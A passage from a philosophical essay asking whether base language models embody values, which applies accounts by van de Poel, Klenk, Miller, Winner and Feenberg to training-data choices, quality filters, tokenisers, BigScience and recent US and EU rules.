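In a passage that Miller quotes, they contrast sea dikes with knives. Engineers build a dike to protect people from floods, and this function is hardly distinguishable from the value of safety, so the dike embodies safety. A kitchen knife can contribute to a value such as health when someone chops vegetables with it, but it doesn't embody health because its function is only to cut. Good intentions aren't enough to make an object embody a value either. Van de Poel's example is a pacemaker that is meant to improve people's lives but fails to because it is badly designed.

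An artifact can embody a value only through its physical properties. Miller explains that a rare stamp may be valuable but does not embody value through its rarity, because rarity is not a physical property. By the same reasoning, the price of a base model's weights is not evidence of which values the model embodies.

*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon 2021) explains that the account separates the value designers intend from the value the artifact embodies, and both from the value people realise by using it. If the small trials had misled the founders and their full model had sided with workers, loyalty would have been an intended value but not an embodied one. If the model worked as planned but customers used it only to write crime novels, it would embody loyalty without anyone realising much of it.

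The planned model passes this test if loyalty to an employer counts as a value. The accidental model fails, even if it persuades many workers to keep quiet, because nobody designed it for loyalty. Any leaning that a real base model picks up from web text without its developers intending it also fails, but traits that developers deliberately add through the training data could pass. Van de Poel has since extended the account to AI and concludes that artificial agents that learn their values from their surroundings initially embody none. A base model may not be an agent in his sense, but it acquires most of its leanings in much the same way.

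Van de Poel recognises that this result can seem wrong. Suppose a recommender system regularly traps its users in echo chambers, although its designers only wanted to serve them. He would say that the system fails to embody the positive value of truth, not that it embodies untruth, and that the designers have a duty to redesign it once they know about the harm.

He regards an artifact as a physical structure combined with a plan for using it, so people can redesign it without changing it physically, by working out a new plan and communicating it to others. If the first company noticed its model's accidental lean toward loyalty and began selling the model as an adviser that keeps staff loyal, the model could start to embody loyalty without any change to its weights. An instrumentalist might readily accept this, since the value would have come from the company's plans for the model.

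### When nobody knows the maker's purpose

Michael Klenk, who gave the intentional-history account its name, thinks it makes embodied values too hard to discover. People can't observe a designer's intentions, and they can't reliably infer them from the product, because many intentions could explain the same choice. A carpenter might choose wood because it is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or safer than the alternatives. An outsider who found all those workplace threads in a training set could attribute them to the price, the licence terms, a wish for more conversational text, or the founders' views about loyalty.

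Design documents sometimes help identify a designer's intentions. But Klenk describes a case in which one engineer documents a prototype and another copies it exactly for different purposes, and documents those too. The two products are physically indistinguishable but have different histories, so it is unclear which intentions count. Making an exact copy of a physical product takes some effort, but anyone who can download a base model's weights has one, and can release it under a new name for a new purpose.

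This objection is weaker than it may seem. Miller argued against Pitt that a value can be present even if no one can detect it, so the accidental and planned models could differ in a way that no test reveals. The problem is mainly practical. The account is supposed to guide engineers and the people who check their work, but for most commercial models those people would need records that the companies don't publish.

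Klenk's other objection is that if the designers' intentions fix an artifact's value at its creation, the artifact can lose that value by ceasing to serve it but can't acquire a different one. Yet people often use artifacts for new purposes, such as listening to religious sermons on portable cassette players. Van de Poel's broad notion of redesign partly answers this objection, but only by counting users as designers. Tollon adds that if we always have to look to the designers' intentions, the values seem to be in the designers' heads, and it is unclear why we should say that the technology embodies them.

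### What an artifact affords

Klenk's alternative starts from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance. Gibson described the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same surface can be a seat for one but not the other. Donald Norman, who brought the idea into design, noted that a chair affords lifting only to people strong enough to lift it. Tollon's example is a desk, which affords writing to an adult human and shelter to an animal.

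On the affordance account, an artifact embodies a value if and only if both of these hold:

1. It affords an ability A to a set of people S in conditions C.
2. There is reason to respond positively to A, in which case the value is positive, or negatively, in which case it is negative.

An AK-47 lets almost anyone kill easily. There is strong reason to oppose giving people that ability, so the rifle embodies a negative value, whatever its designers intended.

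Klenk argues that affordances are objective even though they depend on users. An empty chair still affords sitting, and a rifle left on an uninhabited planet could still be used to shoot. Likewise, a base model that nobody has run since its release keeps its affordances, in the sense that certain things would happen if somebody ran it. But getting useful work out of an early base model took skill at writing prompts, so it afforded more to practised users than to beginners, much as Norman's chair affords lifting only to people who are strong enough.

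Since the accidental and planned models have the same weights, they offer the same abilities to the same people in the same conditions. They therefore embody the same values, and Klenk considers it an advantage of his account that physically identical objects don't differ in value. The two models could embody different values only if the conditions differed, for example if one company supplied its model to personnel departments and the other to novelists.

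The two accounts can also disagree about which value a model embodies. On the intentional-history account, the planned model embodies loyalty, which its founders consider good. The affordance account considers the reasons there actually are, not the founders' reasons. There is good reason to oppose a device that readily produces arguments for hiding a dangerous fault, so both models embody something bad, whatever else they embody.

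Some critics reply that an affordance belongs to the artifact and its user together, so the value isn't in the artifact. This seems especially plausible for base models, because weights produce nothing until somebody supplies a prompt. Klenk answers that the physical properties and the context are both necessary, and that neither has priority. He adds that his opponents have the same problem, since designers' intentions are also outside the artifact. These replies won't persuade anyone who thinks that values belong only to people.

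### A murder with a spoon

A more serious difficulty for the affordance account is that it attributes values to artifacts too readily. In the short comic film *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, a man kills his victim with a spoon over many years, so spoons afford killing. If that is enough to embody a negative value, then both spoons and assault rifles embody one, and so do almost all other kitchen items. Van de Poel keeps the designers' intentions in his account because he thinks that without them, every possible misuse would add another value to an artifact, and artifacts would embody far too many.

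Base models make the oversupply much worse. With a suitable prompt, the accidental model can produce advice to stay silent or to call the regulator, a union leaflet, or a speech for the employer's lawyer. If each of these is an affordance we have reason to welcome or oppose, the model embodies nearly every value and its opposite. An instrumentalist could then suggest that the values cancel out. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, mentions this as a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, on which artifacts do embody values but always conflicting ones, and doubts that such a "calculus of values" makes sense. Even if it does, it isn't clear why the values should sum to zero, since the two models don't produce advice to speak up and advice to keep quiet in a balance that makes them harmless.

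Klenk responds by grading affordances. He would first pick out the ones relevant to evaluating an artifact, then describe them in much more detail. Being able to kill easily in any weather is a different affordance from being able to kill only with great difficulty and on sunny days, and we have much more reason to oppose the first. He suggests asking how many people will have the ability, how likely they are to succeed in normal circumstances if they try, and how normal those circumstances are. As a means of killing, a spoon rates so low on these criteria that it has little negative value, if any.

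For example, suppose the first company discovers the lean and retrains its model on a different collection. Suppose also that advice to keep quiet now appears in 1 of 1,000 ordinary attempts, down from 1 of 5, and that each attempt is independent.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the advice in one ordinary attempt | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Workers who get it, if 10,000 ask once | about 2,000 | about 10 |
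| Chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts | 89% | 1% |
| Average number of attempts until it appears | 5 | 1,000 |

Both models can give the harmful advice. If the account did not allow for degrees, it would not distinguish between them, although one gives the advice to two hundred times as many workers.

The example also reveals a gap in Klenk's questions, because he asks how likely people are to succeed if they try. Someone who wants the harmful advice can write a script that makes a thousand attempts, or a prompt that opens with a timid colleague's reply, and will probably get it from either model. Retraining achieved little by that measure, because it mostly helped workers who wanted to know what to do and weren't trying to get a particular answer. A model's lean affects people who aren't aiming for the result, so it isn't obviously an "ability" of theirs.

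The older notion of an affordance includes outcomes that people don't seek. One of Gibson's examples is a cliff, which affords falling off, though people rarely approach a cliff in order to fall. Klenk's general description of affordances also includes both things people do and things that happen to them. To cover leans in base models, his list therefore needs another question: how often does the artifact lead people to a result they weren't seeking?

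Tollon adds that affordances differ in force, meaning whether they invite an action or demand it, and he connects force with research on how people make decisions. He reports that when British employers began enrolling workers in pension schemes unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%. Workers could still refuse, so in one sense they had the same options as before. A base model's default works similarly, since users can ask again or write a better prompt but often won't.

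Tollon also says that the force of an affordance depends on what people care about. One walker may see a forest path as a way out of the woods, while another sees it as the way home. Similarly, a novelist who gets advice to keep quiet may use it as dialogue, while a worker who has found a real fault and is afraid of being sacked may act on it. But Tollon also calls an AK-47 more demanding than a handgun partly because its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible, which ties force to the designers' purpose. If force depended on purpose, the planned model would have more of it than the accidental one even though no user could feel the difference, so it is better to measure force by what people do.

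The answer depends on which conditions of use count as normal. Klenk admits that there is little hope of defining relevance or normality without relying on value judgements, and he settles for a tacit understanding based on our practical interests. That may be enough for rifles and spoons, which people have long used in familiar ways, but there is much less agreement about base models. Few members of the public ever use one directly. The usual customer is a developer who turns it into an assistant, and what matters then is how easily the developer can build a harmless assistant from it. A researcher who uses the base model to imitate survey respondents works in quite different conditions, where the model's lean directly affects the results.

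### "It predicts the text better"

Miller proposes a test that relies neither on the designers' stated intentions nor on a list of affordances. According to his values-principle, an artifact may be said to embody certain values if three things are true:

1. It has a function that is value-laden.
2. It needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively.
3. Nothing else reasonably justifies its having those features.

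His mildest example is a phone that blurs wrinkles in selfies to make people look younger. He says that if part of the phone's processor had no other use, the processor would embody social and aesthetic values. His most serious example, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep different people's ashes apart. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for those features.

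If we apply this test to a base model's weights, the value-laden function would be siding with employers, and the relevant features would be whatever patterns in the weights make the model do so. But training adjusts every weight to lower the loss, so a developer can always say that the patterns are there because they help predict the text. Forum users do tell each other to keep quiet, and a model that gave such advice too low a probability would predict their posts less well.

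The planned model has the same weights, so any alternative justification for the other model is also available for it. If an available alternative is enough to fail the test, neither model passes, even though the planned model's makers wanted the lean. If the alternative must have been the makers' real reason, only the planned model might pass, and the values-principle becomes a version of the intentional-history account. Miller's wording, which asks whether there is any other reasonable justification, fits the first reading better.

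*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that the excuse may be very hard to remove. It argues that language models learn people's implicit values as they learn to imitate human argument, and that they do not keep values separate from knowledge. If that is right, there may be no features in the weights that serve a value without also helping with prediction. It also claims that models will therefore give ethical answers by default, but this doesn't follow. People who advise a frightened colleague to say nothing are also acting on values, such as caution or loyalty, and a model can learn those just as well.

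Still, better prediction can justify a lean only up to the proportion in the training text. Suppose that 20% of comparable replies in that text advise silence. A model that gives silence a probability of 20% has an average loss of 0.50 on the choice between silence and speaking up, while a model that gives it 40% has an average loss of 0.59. Any lean beyond the proportion in the text makes the predictions worse, so its defender needs another explanation, such as a shortage of data or an imperfect training method.

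Accuracy also can't justify the choice of text. If the founders had repeated every loyal post fifty times, the model might predict their altered collection very well and ordinary forum posts worse. Defending the model's lean as accurate would then only mean that the lean is there because the founders put it there. The low price of the collection they actually bought is an ordinary justification for choosing it, and it is the one the other company gave.

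Failing the values-principle does not make a model neutral, because Miller presents the principle as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. He notes that two of his own examples, the HP camera described earlier and early colour film, don't meet it. The film rendered light skin well and dark skin as monotonous. The accidental model could also reveal its makers' assumptions, if nobody tested it on questions from workers because nobody thought of workers as users. That would be evidence of neglect, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the company favoured employers.

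### How it feels to use one

Another approach looks at the relation between people and their tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Don Ihde, who sees technology as mediating between humans and the world, and to Peter-Paul Verbeek, who extended this idea to morality. Verbeek argues that a gun changes the situation before anyone fires it, because it makes its holder a potential gunman and the person opposite a potential victim. Tollon discusses Verbeek's example of the microwave oven, which made eating alone more attractive by making it easy to heat a frozen meal for one.

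A base model could mediate in this way by showing a finished sentence to someone who hasn't yet decided what to say. A worker who reads a fluent paragraph about not making trouble may come to see the fault as a threat to their career rather than to customers. The accidental and planned models would have the same effect on people who don't know the models' origins. But people who learned about the founders' plan might read the same paragraph with suspicion, so on this theory the history could matter as part of the user's experience.

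Miller sympathises with mediation theory but doubts that it can persuade anyone who doesn't share the experience it describes. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually have pulled the trigger. It isn't obvious whose experience should decide what a gun is. With a base model, researchers could avoid this difficulty by giving its drafts to some workers and not to others, then comparing what the two groups decide to do.

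### Neutrality as a claim about likely effects

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, begin by observing that nobody literally believes there are values inside a hammer. They take the neutrality thesis to mean that an artifact's design gives no reason to expect its use to have effects in line with a value. To refute it, a critic has to show that the design by itself makes such effects likely. This reading greatly weakens Pitt's demand that his opponents point to the value in the blueprint.

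The question for the two models is whether someone who knew only the weights could predict which way the advice would tend to go, and they could do so equally well for both. If a model advises keeping quiet 1 time in 5, its developer should expect that advice and plan for it. At 1 time in 1,000, the advice would surprise any one user, but a service with a million users would still produce it regularly. So this version of the thesis, like the affordance account, has to treat embodying a value as a matter of degree, and "likely" has to refer to some pattern of use.

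Swoboda and Lauwaert do not always keep to their own standard. They deny that a cash machine, which reliably tells customers the truth about their balances, embodies honesty, because it has no internal representation of moral concepts. Yet its design gives excellent reason to expect honest statements, which is what their version of the neutrality thesis rules out. If representation were required, a base model would meet the requirement, since it can represent honesty quite well. But it uses that representation to write convincing liars as readily as honest people, so representing the value is not enough to make honest output likely.

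Their main evidence comes from AI agents playing 134 text adventure games. The agents did better on most moral measures when researchers added a model that scored each action for immorality, or instructed the agents to behave well. The instructions are weaker evidence against neutrality than the scoring model, because an instrumentalist can say that whoever wrote the instructions supplied the values and the language model was only the means.

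Swoboda and Lauwaert take no side in the dispute between van de Poel and Klenk over whether a value has to be intended, but they think a designer's intention strengthens the case against neutrality. That is plausible when people know little about a system. If they learn that the founders wanted loyalty and tested for it, they have more reason to think that the lean is real and will appear in situations nobody has tried yet. But someone who already knew how the weights behave would learn nothing more about the planned model's effects from the founders' plan, so a hospital choosing between the two files has no reason to prefer either. They would still learn about the founders, including what to expect from their next model, and a court considering the two companies' conduct would want to know about the plan.

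Heyndels takes a position between the intentional-history and affordance accounts, on which technology can be value-laden because of the functions its designers intended or because of harmful functions they did not intend. The accidental model would then count as value-laden, since its lean is harmful, if we are willing to call an unplanned lean a function. It might be only a side effect, just as we normally say that the heart's function is to pump blood and that its thumping is a side effect. It is also less clear what this position implies about an unplanned lean towards kindness, which does no harm.

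Heyndels also points out that philosophers usually take the neutrality thesis to mean that technological artifacts cannot embody values. One possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and the planned model is one on both the intentional-history account and Klenk's. But an instrumentalist can retreat to the weaker claim that a base model is neutral unless its developers set out to make it otherwise. The planned model is consistent with this weaker claim, but the accidental model is an objection to it if likely effects are what matter. How serious an objection depends on how large the unplanned leans of real base models turn out to be.

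## Do the choices made in building a base model have politics?

Whether or not the accidental model embodies a value, one could complain that its makers' choice of text gave employers an advantage over workers who had no say in it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), is the best-known essay on such complaints. It defines "politics" as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. By that definition, a base model's tendency toward happy endings is not political, but the fact that a model works better for rich people's English than for poor people's may be.

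Winner argues that a particular design can settle a dispute in a community much as a law would, even though other designs were possible. He also argues that some technologies require or strongly favour certain political arrangements however people design them. If the first claim is true of base models, developers could change the models' politics by building them differently, but if the second is true, the important decision is whether to build them at all.

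### Low bridges and hard tomatoes

The famous example of the first claim is Robert Moses's overpasses, which Pitt used in his defence of neutrality. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island hang low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too little for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Caro, Moses wanted to exclude poor New Yorkers as well as black ones, and he also vetoed a railway extension to Jones Beach, his public park.

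The evidence for this is thin. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traces the claim about Moses's intention to two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for him and one with a planner who measured some bridges decades later. Parkways throughout the United States already barred buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted them. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. A critic of Caro quoted by History News Network adds that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges attributed their height to cost.

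*Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999) treats the story as an urban legend. Woolgar and Cooper printed a bus timetable at the end of the article. They had discussed publishing it by itself as a refutation, according to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing. But they did not think anyone had established what Moses really wanted. In a reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denies that his argument depended on whether the story was true. He objected to scholars' use of it as a parable.

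Later measurements supported Caro's account. The planning historian Thomas Campanella, who had long doubted the story, compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three slightly older parkways for *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). The average heights, quoted in Braverman's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017), were 2.73 metres on Moses's road (eastbound) and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella concluded that the engineer was probably right. But a twelve-foot bus is 3.66 metres tall, so it would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the four roads. The lower bridges on Moses's road are some evidence of what he wanted, but they probably kept out few buses that could have used the other parkways. Moses also planned bus drop-off zones at another of his beaches, Jacob Riis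 Park.

Joerges concludes more generally that the power of built things comes from the rules about who may use them and only rarely from their shape. This fits the parkways, where a rule excluded buses before any bridge did, but it fits the other examples in Winner's essay less well. For example, no rule kept people in wheelchairs out of public buildings with steps. The designers had neglected their needs, and Winner says justice requires a remedy once someone has raised the issue.

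Winner's most useful example for base models is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The researchers also bred harder, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. Winner knows of nobody who thinks this was a plot. Agricultural research had favoured big growers for decades, and its ordinary standards of success kept leading researchers to build machines that suited them.

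The accidental model resembles the harvester more than the bridges. The first claim can therefore be true without a developer having a secret agenda, as long as the developer made a choice that others could reasonably have made differently and that regularly benefits some people at the expense of others.

### From the web to the training mix

Developers make many such choices before a base model exists, starting with where to get the text. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. This was an easy way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading, but it let the users of one website help decide what the model would learn. Even a crawl of the whole web would miss people who are rarely online. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, call this a data divide and warn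 that companies tend to use web text because it is convenient, whether or not it suits the purpose.

When developers choose which languages to train on, they are partly choosing whom the model will serve. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, then affects how well the model serves them. Developers usually build its vocabulary from the most frequent strings in a sample of text, so it splits text in languages that are rare in the sample into smaller pieces. Petrov and colleagues, in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. If a service charges by the token, speakers of the language that needs more tokens pay more for the same paragraph. They can also fit less text into the model's limited input.

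*(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes Jenny Davis's distinction between artifacts that refuse an action and those that discourage it. The distinction suits base models because a tokeniser only discourages the use of a language, whereas a low bridge refuses a tall bus.

Next, developers filter the text for quality. The filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 is old, but the company published its formula. Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describe training a classifier to tell reference texts, such as Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages, from ordinary web pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, higher if the page resembled the reference texts. They then kept pages at random, using a distribution that works out to

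chance of keeping a page = (2 − s)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of being kept | Pages kept out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42% | about 4,240 |
| 0.7 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 260 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | about 30 |

Suppose pages from one town typically score 0.9 and pages from another 0.7, because the first town's writers sound a little more like Wikipedia. If the towns publish equally many pages, the first ends up with four and a half times as much text in the training data, even if nobody decided that its residents matter more.

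Gururangan and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on about 910,000 articles from some 1,400 American high school newspapers, which they matched to data about each school and its surroundings. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. On other kinds of text, its scores did not track factual reliability or literary acclaim, which weakens the defense that it favored those newspapers because they were better.

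Later studies covered much more of the web. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites and tested ten filters on the sites' pages. Some quality filters in effect selected for topic, and some language filters missed English from certain parts of the world. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and found that newer quality filters also change the mix of both, although the developers had only asked for quality. The study can't show whether these filters still favour wealthy places, because it classified pages and not their authors. All three studies measured which text passes the filters. Experiments that vary the training data are needed to show how much that changes a model.

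Even deduplication, the routine removal of repeated text, can change which side of a dispute dominates the training data. Suppose 400 newspaper sites carry the same agency report of a strike, which quotes only the company, while 100 strikers each write their own blog post. The company's version makes up 80% of the documents before deduplication and about 1% afterwards. The first figure reflects how often each account was published, and the second how many distinct accounts there were. Either could be called the true proportion, so defining a neutral model as one that matches its source text doesn't settle which to use.

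Developers also decide how often a model trains on each source. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times during training but through less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. It therefore trained on each Wikipedia sentence almost eight times as often, on average, as on each sentence from the filtered web pages. Developers can adjust the mix again during midtraining.

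Winner says people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because investment and habit soon fix the early choices. This is only partly true of base models. A developer can change the mixing weights for the next model, or correct some things in midtraining, but can't easily replace a tokeniser once training has begun. Teams also reuse filters and cleaned datasets across projects, so a choice one team made for convenience can outlast the model it was made for.

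These choices have politics in Winner's first sense, to different degrees. The tokeniser's effect on prices is direct, and anyone can check it. The school newspaper result shows that wealth affects whose writing gets into the data, but the effect on the students' power is indirect and nobody has measured it. Claims about political leanings measured in the finished models need separate evidence.

### Does a training run need a captain?

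Friedrich Engels made a version of Winner's second claim in 1872, when he argued that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution, because somebody has to coordinate the work. Winner regards the atom bomb as the clearest case, since no country could safely leave control of one to an open debate. Nuclear power is a more disputed case. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, thieves might try to steal it, and governments would have a strong argument for wiretaps, background checks and searches.

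He distinguishes the claim that a technology *requires* certain social conditions in practice, as a car requires wheels, from the weaker claim that it is *strongly compatible* with them. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim when they said it suited democratic, decentralised societies. The conditions can also be internal to the system, such as discipline aboard a ship, or external, in society at large.

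Pretraining a large model takes thousands of processors for weeks and trillions of tokens of text. BigScience was an attempt to show that this isn't limited to a few rich companies. Its members also wanted to avoid the industry's habit of "train first, ask questions later". The project began in 2021 with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors, and ended in 2022 with BLOOM, a multilingual model. Akiki and colleagues report that over 1,200 people registered and that at least 365 of them, in 38 countries, contributed to what the project released. Participants worked in 30 groups, tried to decide by consensus, chose the languages deliberately, and wrote an ethical charter that recognised several values without ranking any as less important.

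BigScience disproves the strict claim that a large base model requires a private company in charge. It is weaker evidence that training can do without central authority, because the project still needed a timetable and someone to enforce it, as Engels would have recognised. The supercomputer was available only for a fixed period, so groups that should have waited for one another's results had to work in parallel. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face, the company that hosted the project, often supplied staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those staff. They also admit that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model on existing data. In a survey that only 24 participants answered, most of those who wanted changes asked for more steering, more funding or a chance to join earlier, and some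 criticised the dominance of English.

The costs have also risen. Meta reported using up to 16,000 processors at once to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, about six times as many as Jean Zay had in total. Training at this scale makes control by some large institution hard to avoid, but that institution need not be private, since governments could still pay for a machine of that size.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, spread the power to use a model much further than the power to decide what it learned. Winner remarks that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock "needs only a caretaker". A finished model is rather like the ship at the dock. Universities and small companies can run and fine-tune it without permission from whoever trained it, although the largest models still need expensive hardware. But they can't change the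 original training, for example by reversing the filtering or adding a language. Olmo 3's training data is also published, so outsiders can inspect the choices behind it and, if they can pay for the computing, make different ones.

Owners of base models may come to guard the weights much as plutonium is guarded. If a stolen model could help someone do enormous harm, its owners would have a strong argument for strict control. That argument would not apply to every base model, because it depends on how dangerous the model is.

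Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, apply the second claim to governments that use AI. They argue that AI needs data, expertise and infrastructure, so it requires new forms of governance and attracts partnerships with private companies, which can then gain power over public services. AI attracts these partnerships without requiring them, because a government could train its own model or run an open one. But buying from a large supplier is easier, and after a few years the government may no longer have staff who could train or run a model themselves.

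Longo and Coeckelbergh think that readers of the 1980 essay have focused too much on single artifacts and their direct effects, and too little on how technologies shape the conditions under which politics happens. They also argue that the politics of social media algorithms are less determinate than those of bridges, because companies constantly adjust the algorithms. Base models are closer to bridges in this respect, since their weights stay the same after release and everyone who builds on them inherits the same choices.

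So large-scale pretraining is strongly compatible with concentration but does not strictly require it. This claim is much weaker than the one about the bomb, and it leaves people some choice about concentration.

### Choosing which values to build in

Feenberg's critical theory of technology, which he now calls critical constructivism, is about how such decisions get made. *Critical Constructivism* starts from three statements that seem to contradict one another: technology does not develop along one inevitable path, capitalist and communist countries ended up with similar factories and similar bosses, and engineers generally make their decisions rationally, using evidence and technical knowledge.

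Feenberg argues that Soviet factories turned out like Western ones because the Soviet Union imported machines and methods that Western owners had developed to control unskilled and unmotivated workers, and that form of control came with them. Nobody was being irrational, since each technical decision could be rational given who was in charge and what they were trying to achieve. But the outcome was not inevitable, because different people in charge would have had different rational options.

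He calls managers' freedom to make such decisions without consulting the people affected "operational autonomy". The decisions then tend to preserve that freedom. Over time, social demands and technical requirements merge into what he calls a technical code, a standard way of designing something that engineers come to take for granted. The quality filter may well be an example. A team that wants a high benchmark score has good reason to prefer text that resembles an encyclopedia, and a team at another company can copy the method without knowing that it disfavours school newspapers from poorer areas. This would also explain why laboratories with different owners might produce models with similar leans, even if prediction itself does not cause them.

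Feenberg rejects the instrumentalist idea that pursuing other values always reduces efficiency. A new design can sometimes serve aims that seemed to conflict, as the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists. Deduplication is an example from pretraining. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that it made models reproduce memorised text about ten times less often and reach the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. People worried about privacy and people worried about the electricity bill could both support it. Some choices still involve a trade-off, such as the even split in the professor example, which would reduce accuracy.

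Feenberg wants the public to have more influence over these decisions, but doesn't propose replacing the experts. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed that their water looked and smelled wrong, and a scientist who tested it found lead. Their complaint had to be translated into technical terms before anyone could fix the pipes. Similarly, speakers of a minority language might notice that a model writes their language badly, and engineers would have to work out whether the cause was the tokeniser, a language filter or a shortage of text.

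Feenberg says most public interventions come after a product is released. This is a problem for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies, though a complaint can still change the next model. BigScience brought outsiders in while its goals were still open, so it is a better example of what Feenberg hopes for than most public controversies. He distinguishes democratic control, in which people choose the coordinator they work under, from collegial control, in which skilled people keep much of their independence and advise the person in charge. But BigScience was mostly collegial. Its participants were volunteers, largely computer scientists, and the millions of people whose text a model learns from had no vote.

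It isn't clear who should have a say in how a base model is built. The model may draw on text from nearly every country, and a majority of its users could prefer a slant that harms a minority. Feenberg concedes that democratic publics make bad decisions, and cites the anti-vaccination movement. He replies that experience with dictatorship and democracy favours democracy in general, and he sees no reason to exempt technology. His argument supports wider consultation, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do when some of the people consulted consider a text hateful and others consider it scripture.

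### Who answers for the filter?

Miller also discusses Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who used neutrality as an excuse, as arms dealers have. Speer told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with technical matters and not with politics. He later admitted that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their tasks, and that they had no moral scruples about their work because technology seemed neutral. People who think they are only making a neutral tool have little reason to ask what it is for.

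Miller also thinks that some artifacts are so bad that nobody should build them, whatever good use someone might imagine. He argues that it would be wrong to build death camps even for zombies. If the camps were neutral, one would have to weigh their possible benefits against their harms, which he compares to defending slavery on the grounds that it lowers prices. This argument applies to objects made for one evil purpose, but not to a base model with an unplanned lean, whose benefits and harms one would want its developers to weigh.

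His point that new tools change what we can reasonably expect of people is more useful here. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye, and nobody blamed them for missing a difference of a few centimetres. Once photo-finish cameras were available, a judge who didn't use one would have been negligent. Similarly, a developer in 2020 could plausibly say that nobody knew whom a quality filter excluded. Since the studies of school newspapers and personal websites, a developer who doesn't check whom a filter excludes has less of an excuse, even if the filter's bias is accidental.

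People who use a model and companies that build products on it remain responsible for what they do with it. Feenberg adds that appealing to the conscience of individual designers isn't enough, because their employers decide what counts as success. An engineer who finds that a filter discards too much text from poor areas may still have to use it if the employer's only target is the benchmark score.

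### What the law means by neutral

American and European rules now cover some of these choices, in very different ways. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

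This is close to a legal statement of the instrumental theory, since it accepts values that come from the user. The word "intentionally" adds something like the intentional-history account, so the planned model would break the rule but the accidental one apparently would not. The order also lets suppliers comply by disclosing things like system prompts, specifications and evaluations. An evaluation could reveal a lean from pretraining, but prompts and specifications mostly describe what the developer did after pretraining.

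The order doesn't meet its own standard. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. A government that decides which views count as dogma, and makes contracts depend on that decision, is helping to choose the values in the product. That may be legitimate for an elected government spending public money, but it is hard to describe as keeping values out.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight models, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. It does not require base models to be neutral. The publication duty began to apply in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, the summary covers every stage of training from pretraining onwards and lists the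 main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. The law's main stated reason for the summary is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

Such a rule rests on the assumption that the choice of training text matters to people outside the company, which is closer to Feenberg's view than to the instrumental theory. But it gives them only information, with no say in the decision. The template also mainly covers where text came from, and does not require the provider to publish its quality filter's settings or each source's weight. Gururangan and colleagues could test GPT-3's filter because OpenAI had described how it worked. They could not have learned from a list of domains which school newspapers the filter was likely to throw away.

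## Does learning to predict text carry values of its own?

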